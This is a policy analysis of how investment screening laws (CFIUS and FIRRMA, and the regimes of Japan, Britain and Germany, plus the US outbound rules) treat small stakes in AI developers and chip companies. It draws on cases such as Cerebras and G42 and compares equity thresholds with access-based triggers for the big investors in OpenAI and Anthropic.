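Presidents seldom have to intervene. They made nine decisions on CFIUS cases filed from 2016 through 2025, and two recent orders involved whole businesses, not minority stakes. Fenwick's *Trump Blocks $2.9M Chip Deal Over National Security Concerns* describes an order of January 2, 2026, that undid HieFo's purchase of chip-making assets 20 months after the deal. Paul, Weiss' *Executive Order Requires Chinese Owners to Divest from US Technology Company* describes an order requiring the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter, an American business. Both companies also had to certify that they had destroyed or transferred all relevant intellectual property and nonpublic source code, though auditors can't check what engineers remember.

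### Cerebras and G42

The best-known dispute over a small stake in an AI company involves Cerebras Systems, a California company that designs unusually large AI chips. Its customer G42, an AI and cloud company based in Abu Dhabi, supplied more than 80 percent of its revenue and agreed to buy $335 million of its shares.

The stake was probably modest in percentage terms. Cerebras raised money in 2025 at a valuation of $8.1 billion, double its 2021 value according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). The planned investment comes to about 4 percent of the 2025 valuation and 8 percent of the 2021 one, so a 10 percent threshold would not have covered it in either case.

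The parties voluntarily notified CFIUS about a sale of voting shares. Cerebras had filed for a stock market listing in 2024 and was trying to go public during the review. The parties then changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, argued that CFIUS no longer needed to review it, and asked to withdraw their notice. The case stayed open until March 2025, when Cerebras announced that it had CFIUS clearance, although EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* presented the change as the end of the matter.

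The law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, so it is not public whether CFIUS accepted the argument that the deal fell outside its jurisdiction. The word "clearance" suggests that it did not, because CFIUS clears only deals within its jurisdiction. But companies and reporters use the word loosely, so this is weak evidence.

The listing took much longer. On October 3, 2025, shortly after raising $1.1 billion privately, Cerebras withdrew its application, as Reuters' *AI chip firm Cerebras files to withdraw highly anticipated US listing* (2025) reported. In December, Reuters reported that a new filing did not name G42 among the investors, and that Reuters could not learn why. Cerebras filed publicly again on April 17, 2026, and in its prospectus of May 13 offered 30 million shares at $185 each, or $5.55 billion in total.

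Accounts differ on what delayed Cerebras's IPO. Verdict connects the original delay to the security review. TechCentral.ie's *AI chipmaker Cerebras makes second attempt at Nasdaq flotation* (2026) says the company wanted time to improve its financial reporting and planning. According to TNW's *Cerebras files updated IPO terms*, the review sank the first attempt and the switch to non-voting shares cleared the way for the second. That explanation is too simple, because Cerebras withdrew its application six months after it announced clearance, and G42 had apparently left the list of investors before the company filed again. The review probably caused the early delay, but the public record doesn't explain the rest.

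### Why giving up votes was not enough

Swapping voting shares for non-voting shares helps only under the older control test, because ordinary votes don't count under the access test.

Cerebras designs advanced AI chips, so it was almost certainly a TID US business. G42's investment would then be covered if it gave G42 any of the listed access or rights. An investor can get these with non-voting shares, through either the terms of the shares or a separate agreement signed at the same time. If G42 was to get neither control nor any of these, Cerebras was right that CFIUS had no jurisdiction, but the lack of voting rights was only part of the reason.

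The change also left the customer relationship as it was. A company that gets more than 80 percent of its revenue from one buyer will take that buyer's wishes seriously, whether or not the buyer has a shareholder vote. CFIUS could argue that this gave G42 an "ability" to participate in decisions, since the rule's definition of involvement uses that word. But the influence came from G42's orders, and the rule covers what an investor gains through its investment.

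Reuters had reported that US officials worried about Middle Eastern companies giving China access to advanced American AI technology. If that was the main fear, export controls were the natural tool, and the type of share G42 held made little difference, because G42 could obtain the chips as a customer without owning any shares.

Cerebras's 2026 prospectus illustrates two further weaknesses of a test based on votes. It describes a class of non-voting shares, Class N, each of which converts into one ordinary share with a vote. A foreign investor that held such shares could be passive on the day it bought them and a voter later. The ordinary shares carry very little power anyway. The Class B shares have 20 votes each and about 99.2 percent of the total, so everyone else together has less than 1 percent. An outside investor in a company like this gives up almost nothing by giving up its votes.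 (The prospectus dates from after G42 had disappeared from the reported list of investors, and G42's own shares may have had different terms.)

New customers probably reduced G42's influence more than the change of share class did. Cerebras's revenue grew from $290.3 million in 2024 to $510 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026). In January 2026, Cerebras announced a contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion, under which the two companies will also design models for future Cerebras hardware. That work presumably involves a close exchange of technical information, and a foreign customer could also get such information without buying shares.

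### The forced sale of a stake in Rain

In another case CFIUS reportedly went further and made the investor sell its stake. Rain AI was a Silicon Valley start-up that designed chips to save power by processing data close to where they store it. Sam Altman of OpenAI was an early investor. Rain raised $25 million in 2022, with Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, as a lead investor.

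Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023) reported that CFIUS had reviewed Prosperity7's investment in the startup and told the fund to unwind it sometime in the previous year. Prosperity7 sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. CFIUS declined to discuss the case, and none of the companies involved replied to requests for comment.

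Bloomberg didn't report the size of the stake or the rights that came with it. Lead investors often ask for a board seat and regular information, but nothing public shows that Prosperity7 had either. CFIUS may have relied on the access test or concluded that the fund could control Rain. The case is therefore good evidence that the committee will undo a venture investment in a young AI hardware company, but it reveals little about which right, if any, set off the review.

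Prosperity7 may have been an investor for a year or more before it sold its stake, and the sale could not have recovered any technical papers the firm had received by then.

Rain later closed almost entirely after failing to find a buyer. The Information reports that OpenAI considered acquiring it but bought only some of its patents. In 2019, OpenAI had signed a nonbinding letter to spend $51 million on Rain's chips if a trial succeeded, but it never bought any. Losing a lead investor probably hurt Rain, but these accounts don't attribute its failure to CFIUS.

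### What happened to start-up funding

Two disputed deals provide little evidence about the thousands of investments that never reached CFIUS. The most direct evidence on those comes from a study by the economist Fiona Paine, summarized in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025). She compared start-up funding in the 27 industries listed in the first version of the mandatory filing rule with funding in other industries, before and after FIRRMA. If funding in both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the gap that opened between them measures the effect of the law.

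Chinese venture firms funded about 39 percent fewer start-ups in the listed industries, relative to other industries. The total number of start-ups that received venture funding in the listed industries fell by 10 percent, a surprisingly large drop. Before FIRRMA, Chinese investors took part in only about 10 percent of funding rounds in these industries, so a 39 percent cut in their activity would directly affect about 4 percent of rounds, even if nobody replaced them.

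Paine traces much of the rest to American investors. Those that had previously invested alongside Chinese firms cut their investment in US start-ups by about 29 percent relative to their investment abroad, and those that had partnered with Chinese firms more often made larger cuts. One reason is that the Chinese firms brought more than money. For example, American biotech start-ups with Chinese investors had been 22 percent more likely to register drug trials in China. Start-ups that had relied on Chinese money also found it harder to raise their next round, and the biotech companies among them were more likely to suspend a drug project or license it to someone else.

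These estimates have several limits:

- The review gives no sample sizes or margins of error for them.
- The comparison depends on nothing else having hit the listed industries harder. They included semiconductors and telecommunications, where trade disputes with China were also growing.
- The Treasury Department replaced the industry list in 2020, so the estimates don't isolate the effect of the current filing test.
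- Paine measured whether start-ups got funded, not what rights their investors received.

The study's most important limit here is that it can't show how much of the decline came from the access test, compulsory filing or larger penalties, because FIRRMA introduced all three together. An access test without compulsory filing might have done less damage. Paine and colleagues also write that CFIUS could previously review only majority stakes, which understates its earlier power, since control never required a majority.

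To assess the benefits, Paine studied American and Chinese biotech start-ups that worked on similar therapies and shared a Chinese investor. Before FIRRMA, when the American company made progress, the Chinese one tended to make progress too. Afterwards this link weakened and the Chinese companies fell further behind. Investors may have been passing on what they learned before FIRRMA, but the same pattern would appear if Chinese drug development had slowed for some other reason, such as the pandemic.

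Older data suggest the same thing. In a study the review also describes, Ufuk Akcigit and four colleagues examined investments by foreign corporations in US start-ups from 1976 to 2015. After such an investment, companies in the investor's home country filed more patents in the start-up's field, and the investor became more likely to cite the start-up's patents. For Chinese investors, the effect was two to three times the average. But patents are public, and citing one is lawful, so the measure may miss the secrets that CFIUS cares about most. An investor may also choose start-ups in a field it was already planning to enter.

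Paine and colleagues conclude that know-how moves through board access, technical collaboration and close observation. This is plausible, but the studies they review measure investment and subsequent patents or drug development. None of them, as described in the review, compares foreign investors that had a board seat or technical briefings with those that held only shares. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, which would be the best available test of whether an access-based trigger catches the right investments.

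The net result depends heavily on how much harm the lost knowledge does. Akcigit and his colleagues modeled the trade-off. When they set the security cost at 2.3 percent of GDP, a figure based on past US spending on nuclear deterrence, raising barriers to foreign corporate investors could be the best policy. When they assumed a more modest cost, lowering the barriers was better.

The review's main example, the display technology company Kateeva, fits either view. American venture firms had lost interest in funding its factories, and in 2016 it raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including two large display manufacturers. In 2019 a convertible loan from a Chinese finance group tightened Chinese control. Senior engineers left, and manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move to China. But Kateeva might have failed sooner without the foreign money.

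### Giving up rights to stay outside the rule

A foreign investor without control can keep its shares and stay outside CFIUS's jurisdiction by giving up the listed access and rights. Some investors have presumably done this, since the rule gives them a reason to, but no published study appears to count them. CFIUS doesn't see most unfiled deals, investment agreements are usually private, and the estimates of FIRRMA's effects don't cover deal terms. The Cerebras case is a partial example at best, because the parties are known to have given up votes but aren't known to have given up access to information.

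Paine's figures suggest indirectly that many Chinese firms left rather than continued as passive investors. A start-up that took passive Chinese money would still count as funded by a Chinese investor, so if most firms had waived their rights and carried on, the number of start-ups they funded should have fallen much less than 39 percent. The firms that left may have valued the rights too much to invest without them, which would support the case for an access test. Or start-ups may have turned them away whatever terms they offered, for fear of a long review or a bad reputation in Washington. The data can't separate these explanations.

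Whether a waiver shows the rule working or being avoided depends on what the investor can still learn and influence. Suppose a foreign fund owns 6 percent of a chip start-up and waives its right to a board observer. If the fund then reads only the accounts, the rule has worked as Congress intended, because the company has its money and the fund has no secrets. But if a partner at the fund still phones the chief engineer every month to hear which designs failed, the waiver has changed the fund's formal rights but not its access. The same is true if the fund pays for its old briefings under a consulting contract.

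A private waiver is also harder to check than a promise to the government. A security agreement with CFIUS may require training, outside audits and reports of violations. Even so, supervision is limited. Agencies made 40 site visits in 2025, about one for every six agreements and sets of conditions in force. The start-up is often the only party monitoring a private waiver, and it may have good reason to keep a wealthy shareholder happy.

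When the investor is harmless, a waiver can deprive the start-up of an experienced adviser without improving security. A German pension fund, for example, might give up its board observer just to avoid a filing. The investor also gives up the safe harbor that comes with clearance. The waiver lasts only as long as both sides want it to, so the fund may ask for its observer back two years later, when the start-up needs another $50 million.

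## How do other screening laws reach small stakes?

Japanese law sets a very low ownership threshold, then exempts many investors that promise the government they will forgo access. By contrast, an investor that gives up a board seat or technical briefings to stay outside CFIUS's jurisdiction usually makes that promise only to the company. Britain and Germany use percentage thresholds to decide who must file, and look at an investor's rights below those levels. The US rules on investment abroad exempt some passive stakes until the investor gains unusual rights.

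### Japan: 1 percent, unless the investor stays passive

Under Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, a foreign investor must normally notify the government before acquiring 1 percent of a listed company in a designated sector, or even a single share of an unlisted one. An amendment passed in 2019 lowered the threshold for listed companies from 10 percent to 1 percent. The Ministry of Finance's *Foreign Investment Screening System Annual Report* explains that holders of 1 percent of the votes can submit proposals at shareholders' meetings. The threshold therefore matches the stake that gives an investor this right.

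The designated sectors include software, data processing and technologies with both civilian and military uses, so an AI developer would probably be in one of them, even though AI isn't listed by name. It is less clear whether the developer would be in a "core" sector, the more sensitive group, because the core software categories are narrower.

The same amendment created an exemption, which Fukutomi (2026), in *Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act*, describes as a way to preserve liquidity for passive foreign investors. An exempt investor accepts three conditions:

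- Neither the investor nor anyone closely related to it will join the company's board.
- It will not propose to the shareholders' meeting that the company sell or dispose of its business in the designated sector.
- It will not access nonpublic information about the technology used in that business.

In a listed core company, most investors must also stay off committees that make important decisions about the core business, and may not send the board written proposals that demand a response by a deadline. The exemption covers only stakes below 10 percent. Foreign financial institutions need to meet only the first three conditions, and their stakes in listed companies have no upper limit.

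The investor reports its purchase within 45 days and pledges to meet the conditions while it holds the shares. If it breaks the conditions, the government can order it to comply and may eventually make it sell.

Foreign governments and most state-owned companies can't use the exemption. Since May 2025, neither can investors that must help a foreign government collect information relevant to Japan's security. A related group, which includes investors whose decisions are controlled by people or organizations with that duty, can still use it for some listed core companies if they meet two more conditions. They may not see any nonpublic information about the core business except facts about its directors and finances, and they may not send staff to the company or recruit its employees. FIRRMA's access test has no ban on recruiting, which would be useful for AI because engineers who change jobs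 can take training methods with them without copying a document.

The exemption isn't available for unlisted core companies. If an unlisted AI developer were in a core sector, a foreign pension fund would need clearance to buy one share, even if it wanted only the annual accounts. The rule for listed companies still has a gap, because a foreign chip company could buy 0.9 percent of a listed developer and receive monthly technical briefings while staying below the threshold for share purchases.

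### What Japan's figures show

The government received 3,401 prior notifications in the year to March 2026, up from 594 in the year to March 2019. The 1 percent threshold explains only part of the increase. Notifications had already risen to 1,946 in the year to March 2020, after the government added cybersecurity-related sectors and before the lower threshold took full effect in June 2020.

In the latest year, Japan received only 249 notifications about share purchases in listed companies. Another 1,623 concerned purchases in unlisted companies, and 1,316 concerned shareholder votes on directors or on transfers of a sensitive business. Exempt investors filed 801 reports after investing. Clearance took 9.2 business days on average. A low percentage threshold seems workable if passive investors can get an exemption, although Japan also has several ministries to share the work.

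Japan's Ministry of Finance found 580 missed filings that year and 1,184 two years earlier. It attributes most of them to ignorance of the rules or poor internal procedures, and says that many missed prior notifications involved actions such as appointing directors. An access-based trigger could lead to similar mistakes, because an investor knows when it has bought shares but may not realize that voting for its own nominee requires a separate filing.

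The ministry says it continuously monitors exempt investors. It can check who sits on a company's board, but it will have much more trouble learning whether an investor's engineer has seen a technical paper. Its report gives the number of exempt investments but not the number of broken promises, and the ministry has imposed no penalty since the 2019 amendment. An investor's promise gives the government a legal basis for acting on a breach but doesn't help it discover one.

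The exemption may also discourage useful involvement. Kanemoto's 2020 *Revised Foreign Exchange Act Goes into Effect* reported concerns that the new rules might constrain foreign investors' engagement with companies. For example, a fund that owns 3 percent of a core company and thinks the company's core business is badly run would lose the exemption if it sent the board a written demand with a deadline.

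The 2019 amendment required a review after five years. A government advisory council carried it out, and its recommendations led to another amendment in May 2026. The main changes extend the law to foreigners who buy control of a foreign company that already owns Japanese shares, and to domestic investors acting for high-risk foreigners. They leave the 1 percent threshold and the exemption's conditions as they were. Most of these changes will take effect by June 2027. The government also plans to drop the filing for reappointing the same director and to narrow the technology sectors. It evidently considers the basic design sound, but the published results cover filings and delays, not how much technology stayed in Japan.

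### Britain: percentages first, influence below them

Britain's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* treats an investor as gaining control when its shareholding rises above 25 or 50 percent, or reaches 75 percent. In 17 sensitive areas (listed in HCR Law 2024), including AI, the investor must get approval before crossing any of these thresholds. A purchase made without approval is void, and the same rule applies to the acts listed in U.S. Steel's charter.

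The Act applies to "a person", so it covers British investors as well as foreign ones. This makes it a closer model than FIRRMA for a special share meant to screen every new investor in a developer.

The British government can call in a deal for a stake below 25 percent if the deal gives the investor "material influence" over the company's policy. According to HSF Kramer (2021), an investor may have such influence even with a low shareholding. Shoosmiths' *The National Security and Investment Act 2021* lists other interests that count, such as long-term contracts, commercial exclusivity, options, intellectual property and the power to choose directors. This test is usefully broader than FIRRMA's because, in a case like Cerebras, a British official could have considered G42's orders together with its planned shareholding. The term "material influence" comes from merger law, and competition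 officials have also applied it to AI partnerships.

An investor with a 1 percent stake and a monthly technical briefing has access to information but may have no influence over the company's policy. The Act partly deals with this by covering assets as well as companies. Its definition of assets includes information and techniques with economic value, and the government can review a deal that gives someone the right to use them. It could therefore review a license to use a developer's model weights even if the buyer acquired no shares, which CFIUS generally could not do.

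The test also does not apply to a purchaser that already had material influence, according to Shoosmiths. An investor that holds 15 percent and already helps to shape a developer's strategy could therefore get a second board seat without meeting the test, and the government would need another ground for review.

Under the British test, an investor below 25 percent can reduce the risk of a review by giving up its board and commercial rights. But no fixed list of promises guarantees an exemption, and above 25 percent, a promise to stay passive doesn't remove the duty to file. The government learns about larger stakes from required filings, but it learns about smaller ones only from voluntary notices or its own inquiries.

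Shoosmiths' *National Security & Investment Act (updated)* reports that in July 2021 the government limited the AI category to three higher-risk uses: identifying and tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cybersecurity. A developer of general-purpose models might therefore have to ask whether work such as finding software flaws brought the whole company within the category.

The government later invited evidence on how the Act was working and published the outcome in April 2024. Mishcon de Reya reports that the government then revised its statement on when it expects to call in deals, and updated its guidance to make the system clearer and less burdensome. These changes suggest that businesses wanted more certainty about how the government would use its discretion, and a drafter could expect them to want the same from an access-based veto.

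### Germany: rights that stand in for a larger stake

Germany requires most investors from outside the European Union to file when they reach 10 or 20 percent of the votes in a company in a listed sector, depending on the sector. The threshold for AI is 20 percent. The government can also review stakes above 25 percent in other companies.

Since 2021, Germany's economy ministry has also been able to review "atypical" acquisitions of control, in which a smaller stake comes with extra board seats, vetoes or information rights. The official notice in the Bundesanzeiger, the federal gazette, limits this power to special cases. It also states that further purchases by an existing investor are generally subject to review.

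The information rights in the German rule resemble FIRRMA's access test, but they matter as a means of control. A foreign fund with 12 percent of an AI developer, an extra board seat and a veto over the research budget could plausibly qualify. The chip company with 1 percent and monthly briefings probably could not, because even valuable briefings would not help it run the developer.

An investor can avoid the atypical test by taking ordinary shares without the extra rights. Once the investor reaches the filing threshold, it must file even if it gives up those rights, though it could stay below the threshold by buying 19 percent instead of 20. Because the filing thresholds depend on votes, officials probably have to find many atypical deals themselves, including any whose extra rights appear only in private agreements.

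The Japanese finance ministry's comparison of national systems lists 339 mandatory screenings for Germany in 2025 and 1,135 for Britain in the year to March 2026. Britain had more than three times as many cases despite its higher threshold. The two countries cover different sectors, and Britain also screens British investors, so a drafter can't predict a veto's workload from its percentage threshold alone.

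### The US outbound rules: a list of harmless rights

Since January 2, 2025, the United States has banned some American investments in Chinese companies that work on chips, quantum computing or AI, and required investors to report others. These rules focus on what an investor brings to the company. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) refers to the intangible benefits that often come with American money and help companies succeed. For example, an American venture firm might help a Chinese developer recruit engineers and find customers.

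The rules exempt several kinds of investment, including publicly traded shares and some stakes held through funds. A limited partner can qualify if the fund makes a binding promise not to use the partner's money for a restricted deal. These exemptions end if the investor gets rights beyond "standard minority shareholder protections", according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. Those protections include the power to block a sale of substantially all the company's assets. The same limit applies when a listed company sells more shares, according to McDermott's *OISP's publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act*.

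FIRRMA lists the rights that bring a small stake under review, whereas the outbound exemption gives examples of harmless rights and is lost if the investor gets anything beyond that kind of protection. Suppose an American pension fund owns 1 percent of a listed Chinese AI company and negotiates a monthly call with its chief scientist. The call is not a standard protection, so the fund would lose the exemption even if the Treasury had never considered banning such calls. This approach is harder to evade, but it may also catch a harmless right, such as a right to tour the company's offices. Direct purchases of shares in a private company generally don't qualify for the exemption, however passive the investor is.

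On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed new rules to carry out the COINS Act, which Congress passed in December 2025. Comments are due by December 7, 2026, and the final rules by March 13, 2027. Until then, the existing rules remain in force.

The proposal would ban covered investments in any AI developer in the listed countries, which would also include Russia and Iran. (It calls AI systems "super intelligence" systems, using the Trump administration's new name for AI.) According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), the current ban depends on what a system is for or how much computing went into training it, and some other AI deals are allowed as long as investors report them. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which makes it hard to identify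 advanced models with one benchmark. A charter that protected only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing could become outdated in the same way.

Passive investors would probably keep much of their protection. The new rules would cover only investments above $50,000 and exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) says that the COINS Act largely keeps the existing exemptions, so the limit on extra rights will presumably survive. The proposal would also exempt drug companies' licensing deals with Chinese firms (Liu, 2026, *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*), so, as with FIRRMA, a contract can escape rules that would apply to an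 investment.

Investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, reportable or exempt, and the US Treasury looks for deals that they should have reported or avoided. The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in about 21 months. The number may be small because investors stayed away, relied on exemptions or failed to report, but we can't tell which from the total. The COINS Act requires the Treasury to offer advisory opinions, which could help investors with unusual rights, though Skadden expects the procedure to be narrow.

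The table compares the designs now in force.

| Law | What starts the review | What the investor can give up | What the authority can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1% of a listed company or one share of an unlisted one, in a designated sector | Board seats, certain proposals and nonpublic technology, unless the company is unlisted and core | Reported stakes, board members and pledges, but rarely informal briefings |
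| Britain | More than 25% in a sensitive area; possible call-in for material influence below that | Board and commercial rights, if the stake is 25% or less | Reported stakes, but smaller deals only through voluntary notices or inquiries |
| Germany | 10% or 20% in a listed sector (20% for AI); possible review of atypical control below that | Extra board seats, vetoes and information rights, if the stake is below the threshold | Reported votes, but side agreements only if officials obtain them |
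| US outbound rules | A restricted investment in a Chinese company, with no minimum percentage; no advance approval | Rights beyond standard minority protections, if the investment otherwise qualifies for an exemption | Investors' reports and deals that officials find |

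## Do access triggers or equity thresholds catch the right AI investments?

A 10 percent threshold would catch Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and the stakes that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. A 25 percent threshold would catch only Microsoft's. An access-based trigger would also catch Microsoft's, because it has rights to OpenAI's model weights, and would catch an investor with a 0.5 percent stake and regular research briefings, which both thresholds would miss. But outsiders can't say for certain whether the access trigger would cover Amazon, Google or a Gulf state fund, because the contracts setting out their rights are private or partly redacted.

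### What the big investors hold

Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, counting everything that could convert into shares. Microsoft (2025) valued the stake at roughly $135 billion when the companies renegotiated their partnership in October 2025. The new agreement gave Microsoft rights to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. Those rights last through 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. Microsoft also kept rights to the models' architecture and weights, and to the code for running and fine-tuning them. The companies amended the deal again in April 2026, and Microsoft announced that its license to OpenAI's models and products, which runs through 2032, would no longer be exclusive.

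The two companies also buy from and sell to each other. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, or about 11 percent, in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop 2026).

Anthropic's shareholdings are easier to establish, because the company listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, and had to publish a prospectus. From the final version, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that Amazon owns 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent. All of these shares belong to Class N, which has no votes. Amazon also has notes that would take it to 23.6 percent if it converted them all. It can't do so yet, because the notes convert only while its stake stays within a 12 percent cap. (The cap presumably uses a different count of the shares, since Amazon already owns more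 than 12 percent of those outstanding.)

Investors' votes carry little weight at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. The seven co-founders hold this share through a company they set up, so someone who bought every ordinary share would still lose a vote against them on these matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors.

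Amazon and Google have other kinds of leverage. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121.3 billion with Google over the coming years, whether or not it uses the computing power. Sales of Claude through cloud marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its pricing on their platforms and may learn things about its operations that help their competing models.

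Some of Anthropic's suppliers own small stakes in the company but have very large contracts with it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, lists seven that bought $26 billion of shares alongside the listing. Broadcom paid $1 billion for 12 million shares, or 0.09 percent of the company. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom is also leasing equipment to Anthropic for about $125 billion over five years and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash. As with G42 and Cerebras, the contracts probably bring far more influence than the shares.

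Less is known about OpenAI's smaller investors, because the company filed for its listing confidentially, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported, and has no public prospectus. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, bought shares in 2024. *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous web page from April, puts MGX's stake at 0.69 percent, which would have been worth about $5.9 billion at the time. The figure is unconfirmed, and it isn't publicly known whether MGX has any rights beyond its shares. The same page lists Amazon with 5.88 percent of OpenAI. If that is right, Amazon is a major investor in two direct rivals, and a 10 percent threshold would catch only one of its stakes.

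### Seven investors, two triggers

The table adds three invented investors to these four. A chip company buys 0.5 percent of a developer and gets regular briefings on its unpublished research. An index fund owns 8 percent and sees only what every shareholder sees. A cloud company owns no shares but stores the developer's model weights and runs its models for customers.

The results apply regardless of nationality, since a special share could cover American investors as well as foreign ones. They are also based on the assumption that the charter protects weights, training code and research methods, which FIRRMA's access test mostly doesn't cover today. The last three columns correspond to the three parts of that test.

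| Investor | Stake | Above 10%? | Above 25%? | Technical information | Board position | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27% | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known since 2024 | Arguable |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6%, no votes | Yes, by shares | No | Unclear | None known | Unclear |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4%, no votes | Yes, by shares | No | Unclear | None known | Unclear |
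| MGX in OpenAI | 0.69%, if the leak is right | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chip company | 0.5% | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Index fund | 8% | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cloud partner | None | No | No | Not covered without equity | No | No |

No equity threshold can catch the chip company without also catching the index fund, which is harmless but holds 16 times as many shares. Lowering the threshold to 5 percent would catch the fund but still miss the chip company, which receives the briefings. A threshold of 0.4 percent would catch both, along with many pension funds.

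Whether a 10 percent threshold covers Amazon and Google depends on whether the charter counts shares or votes. Both hold more than 10 percent of the shares but none of the votes. If the charter counts votes, the only holder that the prospectus clearly shows above 10 percent is the founders' company. The Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a sale could create new votes.

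The entries for technical information are unclear. Both companies offer Claude on their own clouds, so the weights are probably on their servers, but a company can run a model for customers without having permission to inspect it. Whether either company can inspect the model depends on contract terms and on security arrangements that neither has published in full.

The April 2026 amendment also makes it debatable whether Microsoft has a say in OpenAI's decisions. Under the amendment, OpenAI's products ship first on Microsoft's cloud unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. That gives Microsoft some influence over where a new model first appears. An official could call this involvement in the release of a protected technology, while Microsoft could call it an ordinary distribution term.

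The most serious gap is the cloud partner, which holds a copy of the developer's most valuable asset but meets neither the access trigger nor the equity threshold because it owns no shares.

The table shows where investors stand today, but a trigger normally applies when something changes, which makes a threshold even weaker. None of the seven suppliers that bought Anthropic shares alongside the listing crossed 10 percent by doing so. Google spent $10 billion but already held more than 10 percent, and Nvidia's $10 billion bought only 0.91 percent. A charter that required consent only for crossing 10 percent would not have required it for any of the $26 billion.

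### What regulators found in the contracts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has seen the partnership agreements. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet (Google's parent) to hand over information about their deals. Its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

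The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and shares of revenue, along with consultation, control and exclusivity rights that varied by deal. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The agreements also provided for sharing sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that a cloud company could learn things about a developer that others in the market could not, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

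This supports the premise of an access-based trigger by showing that consultation rights and technical information do come with investments in AI developers. It is weaker evidence that such a trigger would work better than an equity threshold, because the three investors the FTC studied are the same three that a 10 percent threshold catches today. The FTC didn't study investors with 1 or 2 percent, which would have been a better test. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the inquiry, still thinks the stakes themselves are a problem. According to Lichtenberg, she said in November 2026 that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

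Formal board positions seem rarer than consultation rights. Google had no votes, board seat or board observer at Anthropic, according to court documents The New York Times obtained in 2025. The known example is Microsoft, which got a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board after the board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were looking into the partnership. An equity threshold would not have applied to the seat, because Microsoft didn't get it by buying more shares. An access-based trigger would have required consent, provided it covered new rights for existing investors.

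Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined five AI partnerships to decide whether they counted as mergers. For minority stakes, it used the same "material influence" test that appears in Britain's investment screening law. The CMA reached these decisions:

- In May 2024 it found that Microsoft had no material influence over the French developer Mistral, in which it had invested for a stake of less than 1 percent.
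- In September 2024 it found that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a young AI company, together with a license to Inflection's technology, did count as a merger. It then cleared the deal.
- The same month it dropped its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic because Anthropic's British business was too small to give it jurisdiction. It didn't settle whether Amazon had material influence.
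- In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.
- In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gone on to gain control.

The CMA thus separated Google from Microsoft, whereas a 10 percent threshold treats them alike. That is a reason to look at investors' rights. But the CMA was looking for influence over commercial policy rather than leaks, so its decision on Google doesn't rule out that Google learned something about how Anthropic builds its models.

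The inquiries also show that such a test can be slow. The CMA first invited comments on Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 and took about 15 months to decide whether it had a case. A developer that had to wait that long to find out whether an investment needed consent might run out of money. The Amazon decision shows a risk of tests based on a company's size, because a company that is too small for review in one year can be one of the largest in its industry two years later. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, according to figures in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

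### What 10 percent costs, and how it shrinks

In March 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. At that price, 10 percent of the company cost:

0.10 × $852 billion = $85.2 billion

In November a new group of investors reportedly put $11 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which raises the cost of a 10 percent stake to $125 billion and a 25 percent stake to $312.5 billion. Very few buyers could afford either, so a threshold at either level would create almost no work for officials, but it would also hardly ever apply. An investor could put in $120 billion, more than any of the investors described above has paid for a stake in either company, and still not need consent.

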